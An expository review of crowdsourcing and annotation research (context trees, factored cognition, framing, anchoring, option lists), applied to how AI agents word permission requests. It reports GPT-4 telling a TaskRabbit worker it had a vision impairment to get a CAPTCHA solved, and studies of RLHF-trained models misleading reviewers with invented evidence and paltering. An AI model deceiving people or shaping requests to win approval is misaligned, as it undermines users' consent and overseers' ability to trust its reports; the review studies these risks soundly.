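| No purpose, and the work would be thrown away | 72.3% | 34.3% | 61.4% |

Knowing the purpose made people do more work but had little effect on how carefully they did it. After adjusting for country, Chandler and Kapelner estimate that knowing the purpose raised accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Learning that the work would be thrown away had a much clearer effect, lowering accuracy by 7.2 points. (These estimates count every image, while the table averages over workers, so the differences don't match exactly.) The true drop may be larger, because more people in that group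 quit before marking anything, and they would probably have been careless.

A loss of meaning may not have caused the drop, since workers in the third group who finished rated the task no less meaningful than the second group did. They may instead have realized that nobody would check their work. Either way, the finding suggests that people may take less care with permission prompts they believe to be a formality.

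The small effect of purpose on accuracy probably doesn't carry over to most of an agent's requests. The center of a cell is in the same place whether or not it is a tumor cell, so in this experiment the purpose could only motivate people. Someone deciding whether to send a file needs to know what it is for, because the right answer can depend on that.

### Context Trees

Giving every worker the whole job would defeat the point of splitting it, so Verroios and Bernstein (2014), in *Context Trees*, tried to give each worker a summary of the whole, written by other workers who had also seen only parts. They tested this by asking workers to find the most important passages in a 4,193-word detective story and the most important scenes in a 104-minute film.

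In the story, two police officers are accused of leaving a man to die in a burning apartment. One says the man felt cold, and the other says he felt warm. It turns out that the man was already dead, and that he felt warm to the second officer because the officer's hands were cold from packing snow onto another man's burns. A worker who reads only the passage about the snow would see some first aid, because the passage's importance becomes clear only at the end of the story.

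The method first builds summaries from the bottom up. The researchers cut the story into 29 passages. For each group of four neighboring passages, four workers each wrote a summary. At the next level, other workers read the competing summaries of three neighboring groups, voted for the best summary of each, and wrote a new summary covering all three. They also picked one original passage to go with it, so that workers at higher levels saw some of the story itself. This continued until one summary covered the whole story.

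In the second phase, workers went back down from the top summary, describing the most important event in each part below and rating its importance from 1 to 7. At the bottom, they rated the original passages with all the summaries above them in view, so the worker who rated the passage with the snow knew how the story ended.

Ratings from different branches still weren't comparable, because workers tend to overrate whatever they have just spent time on. The system therefore rescaled each worker's ratings:

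score of a part = (its rating ÷ the worker's highest rating in that group) × score of the larger part it belongs to

No passage could score higher than the section containing it. For example, if a worker rated three passages 3, 3 and 6, and their section had a score of 0.5, the passages scored 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5.

To judge the results, Verroios and Bernstein paid four experienced freelancers to go through the whole story and the whole film and rank the parts. When workers had to choose up to eight scenes from the film, the share that matched the freelancers' choices was 200% to 300% higher with context trees than when workers saw only four neighboring scenes. For the story, it was about 50% higher. In most comparisons, context trees did nearly as well as crowdworkers who had seen the whole work.

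The researchers also tested a simpler version in which workers read only the top summary before rating the passages. This worked about as well as the full tree for the story but much worse for the film, because a single paragraph left out too many plot details. Similarly, an agent's user may need only a line about the goal for a simple job, but may also need a summary of the relevant branch for a long run with several branches.

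The context tree for the film cost $210, compared with $60 for workers who saw only a few scenes and $80 for workers who watched all of it. If r workers look at each of n parts for T minutes each, the simple method takes Trn minutes of work. The tree takes roughly Tr(2n + 3(n − 1)/(b − 1)), where b is the number of parts that each worker combines. With b = 4, this is about three times as much work. For material as short as a film, paying people to watch all of it is cheaper, so a tree makes sense only when the material is too long for one person or the answer is urgent. The evidence is also limited, since it comes from one story and one film.

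### Judging arguments one step at a time

AI safety researchers became interested in decomposition because AI systems might produce work too long or too difficult for one person to check, and many people might each be able to check a small part. Ought, a research nonprofit, studied a version of this idea called factored cognition, which means solving a hard problem through many small pieces of thinking, each done with little context.

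*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) used film reviews by the critic Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false. The expert then built an argument for the claim out of smaller claims, each backed by short quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge saw one step, such as a smaller claim with its quotations, and rated how likely it was to hold. At least four judges rated each step, and the main claim failed if any step failed.

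There were 49 of these arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With the most favorable way of combining the ratings, the stepwise judges rejected 24 of the 25 false claims (96%), but also 14 of the 24 true ones (58%), for a d′ of about 1.5.

That figure is probably too high, because Ought chose the rule after seeing the ratings. The rule was also extreme. In effect, it rejected a claim if any judge rated any step below about 23%. Under another rule, a claim passed only if about three quarters of the judges of each step rated that step above 50%. With the same ratings, this rule accepted nine false claims and rejected 12 true ones, so d′ fell to about 0.4. The judges often disagreed widely about the same step. They also tended to believe the claims, with average ratings above 50% for most claims, even false ones.

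In eight of the nine false claims that got through, judges had missed that key evidence was absent. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The supporting points established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited about its spread. But the reviewer was excited because of the film's artistic treatment of history, not its political statement. The second expert couldn't point out the gap because the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals, and no sentence in the review stated what was missing.

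Other judges saw only a misleading quotation and reasoned well from it. To support the claim that a film was about high-school activists, an expert quoted phrases describing the characters as "rich kids" and "slumming brats". The full review showed that they were immature adults, one of them a college graduate. In such cases, the probability that the claim is true is above 0.6 given the quotation alone, but below 0.1 given the full text as well.

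True claims failed for a related reason. One review conveyed its sympathy for a film through a whole paragraph about the main character's bad day, in which a stranger spoils the plot of her book. No single sentence in that paragraph reveals much about the film's quality, so an expert limited to short quotations could not show that sympathy.

Ought called the experiment exploratory. Its own staff wrote the claims and arguments. Arguments with two levels were not clearly easier to judge than those with one. Larger arguments might have done better, as the researchers hoped, but judges would also have had more steps to get wrong.

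### Summaries of summaries

A year later, OpenAI used decomposition to train a model on a task that its human judges couldn't check in full. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes training a version of GPT-3 to summarize whole novels. Reading one took a person more than 12 hours, so the researchers split each book into passages, about 200 on average. The model summarized each passage, then summarized groups of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary covered the book. Paid, trained labelers either wrote sample summaries for single pieces or chose the better of two summaries by the model. Each piece took them less than a fiftieth of the time needed to read and summarize a book.

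At the larger model size, training on the labelers' partial judgments produced better book summaries than training the model only to imitate human-written ones. The structure also made some errors easy to trace, because a person could follow an isolated fact in the final summary back to the original passage.

To test the final summaries, two labelers read each of 40 popular books from 2020 in full and rated the summaries out of 7. Slightly more than 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6, and more than 15% got a 5, but on average they were much worse than human-written summaries. They also scored significantly lower than the model's work on any of the individual pieces, because errors from every level ended up in the final text.

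In one example from *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance. The model saw only the passage and reported a proposal of marriage. Labelers at the next level had instructions to compare each summary with the text the model had received, which at that level was other summaries. A labeler who followed those instructions would have marked the proposal as accurate. Wu and colleagues also point to themes that build up through details too minor to include in a chapter summary, such as growing resentment between two characters.

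The labelers agreed with one another less when the summaries they were given were less coherent, so poor summaries at lower levels also made the judgments above them less reliable. The researchers proposed letting labelers use the lower summaries as an aid and go back to the book whenever something looked confusing or contradictory. They didn't do this at the time, partely because their models could take in only 2,048 tokens (word fragments) at once. Current models can read far more, but a person who approves an agent's step from the agent's own summary is in much the same position as those labelers unless they can check the original record.

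Both experiments predate today's agents, and designers have since applied many crowdwork methods to language models. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023) draws on 107 papers to compare crowdsourcing workflows with chains of model calls. For instance, a designer who wants varied answers can put the same question to several workers or call a model several times. Models can now do many of the small pieces of a large task, which could free people for judgments that depend on the whole task. The 2026 consent ledger is an attempt to support such judgments.

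## How the wording of a request changes the answer

Two people with the same facts can give different answers when the question is worded differently. Psychologists call this a framing effect. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, cite a classic pair of survey questions about cigarette advertisements on television. One asks whether the government should forbid them, the other whether it should allow them. Anyone who wouldn't allow them should be willing to forbid them, yet the two versions produce different results. Wording affects opinions more than it affects answers about facts.

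An agent about to delete 412 customer records could ask the office manager "Delete 412 duplicate records?", "Do these 412 records match existing ones?" or "Would deleting these records break the firm's data policy?" The agent is asking for permission in the first question, a fact in the second and a ruling in the third. The manager could answer all three honestly and still give inconsistent answers.

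### Asking for a fact or for a ruling

Suppose a company forbids its agent to send personal data outside the firm, and the agent isn't sure about one file. It could ask an employee whether sending the file would break the rule. Or it could ask only whether the file contains personal data, and then apply the rule itself. Logically, both questions should lead to the same decision.

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested this on Mechanical Turk with four invented codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, an apartment building's dog rules, and a forum's comment rules. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal, and had 2,000 pictures or short texts to judge. Twenty people per item said whether each feature was present, without seeing the code, and the researchers counted a yes to any feature as a violation. Another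 twenty saw the code, said whether the item broke it, and then ticked the features that justified their verdict.

People found more violations when they were asked about features. The gap averaged less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, but between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The two groups' verdicts differed by more than chance would easily explain for 37.8% of all meals and 63% of the meals that people found hard to agree on, but for only 3.5% of all comments.

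Missing context doesn't seem to explain the difference. A third group judged the features after learning what the judgment was for, for instance whether a dog would be out of place in a small indoor space, and their answers still differed from those of the people who saw the rule. In checks on smaller samples, it made little difference whether the question asked about "violation" or "compliance", or whether people gave their verdict before or after their reasons.

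Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation, because a wrong verdict could harm someone, whereas calling a medium-sized dog large harms nobody. Part of the gap may also come from false alarms adding up. If a person wrongly says yes to each absent feature 5% of the time, independently, then asking about three features would wrongly flag about 14% of items that break no rule, while asking only about the rule allows just one error. The people who saw the rule did tick 11 of the 12 features less often, which suggests a real change in judgment, but someone who has just decided that a meal is acceptable has little reason to tick "high sugar content".

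The experiment shows that the question people are asked changes where they set the cutoff for a "large" dog. It can't show which group judged better, because there is no correct cutoff. An agent that collects facts and applies the rule itself will probably refuse more often than a person asked directly would, which raises both the catch rate and the false rejection rate. The gap could be smaller for permission prompts, though, because refusing an agent's action doesn't accuse anyone.

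The difference also affects software trained on the answers. Models trained on the feature answers wrongly flagged violations more often than models trained on direct verdicts. Accuracy fell by about as much as it would from discarding between 50% and 95% of the training data. A company would have the same problem if it stored people's answers to an agent's factual questions and later used them to automate rulings.

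### Layouts, checklists and examples

Even the arrangement of the questions on the screen can change the answers. Kern and colleagues recruited 917 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid research tasks, to label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. Everyone read the same definitions, and three people labeled each tweet in each of five layouts.

| Layout | Labeled offensive | Labeled hate speech |
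|---|---|---|
| One screen per tweet, tick any that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds, possibly because people can pass over a tick-box without thinking about it, while a separate question makes them answer yes or no. This layout is probably the most common in practice because it needs the fewest clicks. An agent that shows three possible concerns on one screen and asks the user to tick any that apply may therefore learn of fewer problems than an agent that asks about each in turn. The single screen isn't necessarily the worse choice, though, because it would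 interrupt the user less. The true share of hateful tweets is also unknown, so the layouts that produced more labels weren't necessarily more accurate.

A list of things to check also affects the overall verdict. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to check chatbot answers for particular kinds of error and then give each answer an overall score. Another group gave only the score. The first group's scores followed the listed errors more closely, for almost every kind of error. A security team could therefore write a checklist that draws attention to the right dangers, but a checklist written by the agent could draw attention away from a danger that the agent left out.

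When people answer in free text, examples in the request narrow what they write. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined 14 collections of questions that crowdworkers had written to test language models. The instructions for each collection included a few sample questions. On average, about 73% of the samples followed a single pattern, such as starting with "What is the name", and about 61% of the workers' own questions followed the same pattern.

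Some of that similarity could come from the subject matter, so the researchers also ran a test with ten graduate students. When the instructions contained examples, 68% of the students' questions about the duration of events used "how long", compared with 38% without them. On a second topic, the share of questions with the dominant pattern was 32% with examples and 8% without. Ten students is very few, and they were inventing questions, not making decisions, so the finding applies best to an agent's open questions. A traveler who reads "Any limits I should know about, such as a maximum price?" will probably name a price, because the example also works as a suggested answer. Without the example, the same traveler might have mentioned night flights.

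### What a preference question asks people to compare

The question "Which do you prefer?" doesn't tell people what to compare, though it looks neutral. Suppose an agent buys a non-refundable ticket without checking the user's calendar, and the user turns out to be free that day. If the agent then asks "Was that OK?", the user will say yes if they're judging the result, but no if they're judging the decision to buy without checking.

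Training a system on people's choices, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), requires an assumption about how people choose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, studied whether they could bring people's choices closer to the assumption. They used a simple game in which a vehicle drives across a grid. Each move subtracts one point, a coin adds one, and reaching the goal adds 50. People learned these values and then compared pairs of short paths.

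One assumption is that people prefer the path with the higher score, and another is that they prefer the path with less regret, which is the number of points lost compared with the best possible play. Suppose a vehicle starts ten squares from a goal worth 50 points, loses a point for each square it moves, and gains a point for each coin. Path A drives three squares away from the goal and picks up two coins, for a score of −1. Path B drives three squares towards the goal and scores −3. The best possible total from the start is 50 − 10 = 40, and Path B can still reach it (−3 + 50 − 7), so its regret is 0. After Path A, the best possible total is −1 + 50 − 13 = 36, so Path A has a regret of 4 despite its higher score.

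Both assumptions use the same formula for the chance that someone picks A:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(S_A − S_B))

If S is the score, S_A − S_B is 2 and the chance is 88%. If S is negative regret, S_A − S_B is −4 and the chance is 2%. Software that assumes the wrong S would therefore learn nearly the opposite of what the person meant.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways to influence people's choices. The first displayed each path's score or regret, with 39 to 43 people per group. The second taught people to use one of the two measures, with ten people per group. Both moved people towards the intended measure (p < 0.01 in every case). When people then moved on to a different game, those who had learned to compare scores still did so, but training in regret had no clear effect, perhaps because people found regret tiring to calculate.

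The third way changed only the question, with nine people per group. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", one group read "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" This moved their choices slightly towards the score (p < 0.05). Another group read "Which path reflects better decision-making?", and their choices moved slightly in the intended direction, but the shift could have been due to chance. In a follow-up with ten people per group and some randomness in the game, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people think about where the vehicle ended up. The clearest effect was that people paid more attention to the quality of the decisions, which the researchers had not intended.

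The tests of wording treat each choice as independent, although only nine or ten people made all the choices in each group, so the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest. The results support only the modest conclusions that changing a few words can shift a preference slightly, sometimes in a direction the writer didn't intend, and that explaining the criterion works better than hinting at it. An agent checking whether its method was acceptable should ask about the method.

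### When the requester wants a yes

In these experiments, the people who worded the questions had no stake in the answers, but an agent may have one if its training rewards finished tasks or messages that people approve. Wording that gets a quick yes would then help it earn that reward, whether or not yes is the right answer.

The best-known example comes from a safety test of GPT-4 that OpenAI described when it released the model in 2023. The model needed help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors, and messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker helped. We can't judge from one staged episode how often this happens, but it shows a weakness of asking strangers. The puzzle was real and easy to solve, and only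 the reason for solving it was false, which the worker had no way to check.

A requester can also mislead people just by sounding sure. Hosking and colleagues instructed several language models to answer either in a cautious, uncertain way or in an authoritative, persuasive one. They asked crowdworkers to look for factual errors and to check claims on Wikipedia or Google. The crowdworkers found errors in 7.1% of the cautious answers and only 2.2% of the assertive ones. The researchers carefully checked a sample themselves and found errors in 12.5% of the cautious answers and 24.6% of the assertive ones.

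If the researchers' error rates are right, the crowdworkers caught at most about 9% of the assertive answers that contained errors, compared with at most 57% of the cautious answers that did. The researchers checked only 300 answers across five styles, so each of their rates is based on a small number of errors. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter and made fewer claims. Still, the crowdworkers reported fewer errors in the assertive answers than in the cautious ones, even though the assertive answers contained more.

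In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They didn't tell either model to be persuasive. They rewarded both using automatic stand-ins for human approval. For the stories, these were models that had learned to predict people's judgments, and for the programs, they were a pair of very simple tests of the kind human reviewers tended to write.

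People then judged the models' work on 250 problems of each type. Thirty-five readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per answer, with the story in front of them. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could run it. Approval rose after training while correctness barely changed. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, the catch rate fell sharply:

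| Task and source of rewards | Change in approval | Catch rate before training | Catch rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, model of judgments on this task | +6.0 points | 59% | 35% |
| Story questions, model of general preferences | +9.4 points | 53% | 30% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 70% | 52% |

The reviewers kept up their effort. The readers used their full three minutes in both cases, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. But the answers written after training contained more convincing invented evidence, including statistics, and fewer obvious contradictions. The programs were harder to read, so the programmers relied on running their own tests, and wrong programs often passed them all.

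Later work has weakened the paper's explanation. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code cut each story off after 482 tokens, although the stories averaged about 5,000. In about 87% of cases, the shortened text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model wasn't given the story, so it could reward an answer only for sounding right. With the full story, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, training raised correctness from 49% to 72%, and the rewards also rose.

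That re-analysis covered one of the three setups and did not repeat the tests with people. The code for the programming setup also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun that training. They accept that training on human approval can give a model a reason to mislead, and dispute only how much these experiments show about ordinary training. Whatever made the outputs persuasive, the reviewers' catch rates fell, and people with the story open in front of them accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers.

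A judge who hadn't seen the story couldn't reward the truth, and a user who approves an agent's one-line requests without seeing its run is in a similar position. If a developer trained an agent on such approvals, the agent could more easily learn which phrases win approval than which actions deserve it. This is an inference, since neither team trained a model on real permission prompts.

In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on feedback raised the share of answers with the top rating to over 80%, while four kinds of misleading language became more common. One was paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression. An agent would be paltering if its request mentioned the 381 record pairs with matching phone numbers but left out the other 31. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with agents that an attacker had compromised, and only 8.6% noticed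 that the agent was misleading them.

### Plain wording, trusted facts and second questions

Some of the steering is easy to remove. "Clean up 412 duplicate records?" assumes that the records are duplicates, which is what the office manager is supposed to judge. A plainer version is "Delete 412 records that resemble other records?", followed by the facts about the phone numbers and the backup. A company could also write a few templates for common actions, test them on many people as crowdwork requesters can, and let the model fill in only the details.

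Every wording influences the answer. None of the five layouts for labeling tweets was neutral, and "Which path do you prefer?" left people to pick their own criterion. Telling a model to sound less certain doesn't correct its false statements, and it has side effects. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, models given the cautious instruction refused a reasonable request in 24% of answers, up from 3.5% without it.

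To guard against false statements, a request should take its facts from a trusted record of the run, as in the consent ledger, instead of from the agent's own description. A record can show that there is no backup, but it can't confirm a reason that lies outside the run, such as GPT-4's claim to have a vision impairment. Somebody also still has to choose which recorded facts to display.

Another option is to ask the same thing in two ways. The software could ask "Should the agent delete these records?" and, a few requests later, "Should the agent keep these records?" Someone who says yes to everything would contradict themselves, and the software could then hold the action back. The software could also pair a question about a fact with a question about the rule. People answer those two kinds of question differently, so disagreement between them wouldn't prove a mistake, but it would pick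 out borderline cases that deserve a longer look. None of the experiments above tried this with permission prompts. Asking twice also doubles the number of questions, so it makes sense only for high-stakes actions or an occasional spot check. It can't detect a false belief, because someone who holds one will give the same wrong answer both times.

Showing people their earlier answer and asking them to confirm or explain it is a much weaker check. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people on Prolific choose the better of two chatbot answers and then justify the choice on a separate page. Four times per person, the page showed the rejected answer under a heading that said the person had selected it. People reported only 18 of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the swapped-in answer,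 which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, as specific and accurate.

Nine people who hadn't objected to a single swap described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. To an agent, silence looks like consent whether or not the person noticed the swap. If an agent misremembers a choice and writes "You preferred the later train, so I'll book that", many users may let it pass. A second question is therefore a better check if it asks the person to choose again without showing the first answer.

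Users would probably do better than these participants when the choice matters to them. The answers in the experiment were unfamiliar texts that few people had strong feelings about. In earlier work that Wu cites, people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps when the answers concerned their own moral and political views.

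## Anchoring on suggested answers and listed options

Many requests include a suggested answer. An agent ordering food for an office party might ask, "How many guests should I order for? I suggest 80." A manager who would otherwise have said 40 might now say 60. Psychologists call this anchoring. People's judgments shift toward a value or answer they have already seen.

### How far people move towards a suggestion

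Experimenters usually measure the pull by asking for a first estimate, showing a suggestion, and letting the person revise the estimate. The weight of advice is the fraction of the distance to the suggestion that the person moves:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

The manager moved from 40 to 60 after a suggestion of 80, so the weight is (60 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.5. Someone who ignores the suggestion has a weight of 0, and someone who adopts it has a weight of 1. The weight is undefined when the suggestion equals the first estimate. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* explains that average weights can hide a mixture of strategies. A mean of 0.5 could come from people who all move halfway, or from a group in which half adopt the suggestion and half ignore it.

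Moving towards a suggestion can make an estimate more accurate. If two estimates are equally good and their errors are independent, the best guess is their average, which gives the suggestion a weight of 0.5. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets from 17,296 people. The average weight was 0.32 when the description of the adviser suggested poor advice, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested good advice. So people often give advice too little weight. How much they give also depends on how good the adviser seems, and an agent's guess can look like expert advice.

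Anchoring can happen in two ways. A person may start from the suggested number and adjust it, but stop as soon as the result seems plausible. Or they may look mainly for reasons why the suggestion could be right. The manager might remember that last year's party was crowded, but not that half the staff have since moved to another office. The second can also happen with suggestions that aren't numbers, such as a hotel or a label. Extra thinking time may not prevent it, since people can spend that time finding more support for the suggestion.

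Experts also anchor on suggested answers. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimates. The experts did better overall with the AI, but its estimates influenced their final answers nearly as much as their own earlier estimates did. In about 7% of cases, they gave up a correct first judgment for wrong advice. Anchoring was stronger under a deadline.

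People who answer an agent usually see its suggestion before they have formed an estimate, so there is no initial estimate to put into the formula. Experimenters instead have to compare people who saw a suggestion with people who didn't.

### Crowdworkers and trained annotators

Even useless information can act as an anchor. Eickhoff (2018), in *Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, asked Mechanical Turk workers whether documents were relevant to a search topic, and compared their answers with expert labels. One group first had to answer after seeing only a document's age, its length and a random number called the "k-Index", then saw the title and text and could change their answers. They were right 67% of the time, compared with 81% for workers who saw everything at once. Accuracy was just as high as 81% when workers saw the title and text first and the useless facts second.

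These workers anchored on their own blind guesses, without being given a suggested answer. A phone notification that shows "Delete 412 duplicate records?" similarly puts the question before the details, although the user doesn't have to commit to an answer at that point.

Other people's answers also influence judgment. When Eickhoff showed workers the true counts of earlier votes on each document, accuracy fell from 80% to 76%, apparently because later workers followed early mistakes. An agent that says "three colleagues have already approved this" could have the same effect.

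In another test, workers ranked three documents, of which only document A was relevant. When the third document was unrelated to document B, 12% of workers ranked B first, compared with 35% when the third was similar to B but slightly worse. Marketing researchers call such an option a decoy, because it makes a similar but slightly better option look attractive. An agent could create a decoy by accident if it listed two versions of its own plan, one clearly weaker, next to a single alternative.

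Anchoring also affects people who correct a draft. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, studied five MIT students with months of practice in marking the grammar of sentences. For each of 360 sentences, one student marked every word from scratch and a second reviewed the result. Two more students each corrected the output of a different parser, a program that analyzes grammar. The students correcting drafts didn't know whether a person or a program had produced them, and they had to approve each word actively by deleting a symbol on its line.

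Each parser linked and labeled about 82% of words correctly when judged against the from-scratch version, but 88% or 89% when judged against the version a student had made by correcting that parser's output. This made its error rate appear about a third lower. Each parser also scored higher than the other on the version corrected from its own output, so the students' versions had stayed closer to the drafts they were shown.

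The fifth student compared the versions without knowing their sources, and preferred the from-scratch one in 57% to 64% of disagreements, depending on the parser and the kind of mark. Part of that preference may be due to extra work, since two people had worked on the from-scratch version and only one on each of the others. The preference rose to between 74% and 85% where a reviewer had approved a mark that only one parser had proposed, and fell to between 52% and 58% where both parsers had proposed the same mark.

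### Suggestions from language models

Language models can now suggest labels for tasks that have no single right answer. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 crowdworkers labeled quotes from community conversations, most of them about health and vaccine decisions in New York. Five people labeled each quote. When they couldn't see GPT-4's suggested labels, a majority of the five chose only 40% of those labels. When other groups of five could see the suggestions, a majority chose between 81% and 87% of them.

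The share of GPT-4's labels that all five people chose rose from 8% to as much as 38%. The share was highest when the interface highlighted the labels by default, so that people had to remove the ones they didn't want. Telling people that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference.

The suggestions changed the overall results as well as individual labels. Unassisted majorities found four quotes in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, while majorities who saw GPT-4's suggestions found 19. GPT-4 also appeared far more accurate when scored against the assisted labels. Its average F1 score was 0.79 against those labels and 0.47 against unassisted ones. F1 counts both missed and wrongly added labels, and a perfect match scores 1. A company that judges its agent's suggestions by how often users accept them would overrate the agent in the same way.

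Suggestions didn't save time in that experiment. People spent about 54 seconds per quote without them, 78 seconds with a written list and 66 seconds with highlighted labels, though the assisted groups also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. The assisted groups felt more confident. Suggestions do save time in simpler tasks. In *AnnoABSA* (2026), they cut the average time per example from 34.8 to 24.2 seconds. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two people labeling emotions in short texts took about 50% longer without the model's labels and agreed only slightly less often. The saving probably depends on whether checking an answer is much easier than producing one.

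Schroeder and colleagues used a subjective task, so they could show that labels changed but not that they got worse. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) used a task with right answers. They showed 2,784 people ten tables from company reports and asked whether an AI had read a greenhouse gas figure correctly. The researchers had planted the errors. People caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that broke one of the task's rules, even though the rules were on the screen.

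Half the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected a suggested one. This made them more willing to accept suggestions, whether right or wrong, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. Their overall accuracy was about the same (68% compared with 66%). An agent's prompt often has a similar imbalance, because allowing an action takes one tap while refusing it means explaining what to do instead.

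People with a less favorable view of AI caught more errors, although they also rejected more correct figures. If people who like AI are more likely to use agents, the typical user may catch fewer errors than the average person. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect. The experiment had no group without suggestions, so the difficulty of the tables, rather than anchoring, may explain some of the missed errors.

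### What a closed list does

A list of options suggests several answers and leaves out all others. The agent usually writes the list itself. According to Anthropic's *處理批准和使用者輸入*, a developer guide to handling approvals and user input, Claude generates both its clarifying questions and the options for answering them. The options can therefore reflect the same misunderstanding that made the question necessary.

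Ge, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Before You Optimize*, measured how often a list of options lacks the right answer. They gave agents business problems with missing details, such as whether a courier has to return to the depot, and let them question a language model that played the user and knew the details. The agents had to offer three options with each question. In 132 of 1,129 cases (12%), none of the three fitted.

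When the simulated user had to pick the closest option even if none was right, the agent uncovered all the important missing details in 44.7% of runs. With a fourth option that allowed a typed correction, it did so in 50.6%. The two groups of agents asked different questions, so the extra option may not explain the whole difference. The simulated user also chose the fourth option every time it was needed, whereas a busy person might tap the closest one, and the record would then show a clear decision even though the right option was missing.

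The order of the options matters too. Crowdworkers who compare search results side by side tend to favor the one on the left. Some coding agents have instructions to put their preferred option first and add "(Recommended)" to its label, which gives that option both a favorable position and an explicit endorsement. This helps if the agent knows more than the user about the choice, as with a technical setting, but much less if the question is about the user's own preferences.

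### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Sometimes the best answer is "I can't tell". In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) report five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of a turtle in an animated film. They could always decline to answer by leaving it blank or typing something like "I don't know". Some could also consult an AI model, and the researchers chose questions that it nearly always got wrong.

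In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions without AI and 6% with it. In a repeat with prerecorded AI answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. The other three experiments also tested the effect of paying for accuracy. In the paid groups, people gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
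|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People also rated their confidence | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Paid groups saw a reminder with every question | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| AI advice appeared without a request | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Paying people made them consult the AI a little less and answer more accurately, but it didn't bring back most of the "I don't know" answers. With a reminder on every question, people lost an average of about six cents per question with AI and about half a cent without it. Without pay, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 when AI was available, even though fewer answers were right.

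Participants had no particular reason to expect the AI to be wrong. If it had usually been right, answering more questions would have been sensible, and Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has yet tested whether reliable advice reduces "I don't know" answers as much. The experiments also involved questions of fact, not requests for permission, but an agent often asks a person because it lacks a fact. If the agent includes a guess in its question, the person may repeat it with more confidence than either should have, and the agent will record the answer as confirmation.

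### When good suggestions raise accuracy

Following suggestions raised the pathologists' average accuracy because the suggestions were often right. Whether it does so elsewhere depends on how often the suggestions are right and how well people catch the wrong ones.

Suppose people working alone get 80% of items right. With suggestions, they get 95% of items right when the suggestion is right and 50% when it is wrong. If q is the share of suggestions that are right, their accuracy is 0.95q + 0.5(1 − q), which is above 80% when q is more than two thirds. If they corrected only 31% of the wrong suggestions, the share of the hardest errors that people caught in Beck and colleagues' study, q would have to be above 77%.

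People who see the same suggestion also tend to make the same mistakes, instead of the different ones they would make alone. In the example with 50%, suggestions that are right 80% of the time raise one person's accuracy from 80% to 86%. That gain disappears in a majority vote of three people, which would be right about 90% of the time without suggestions and 89% with them.

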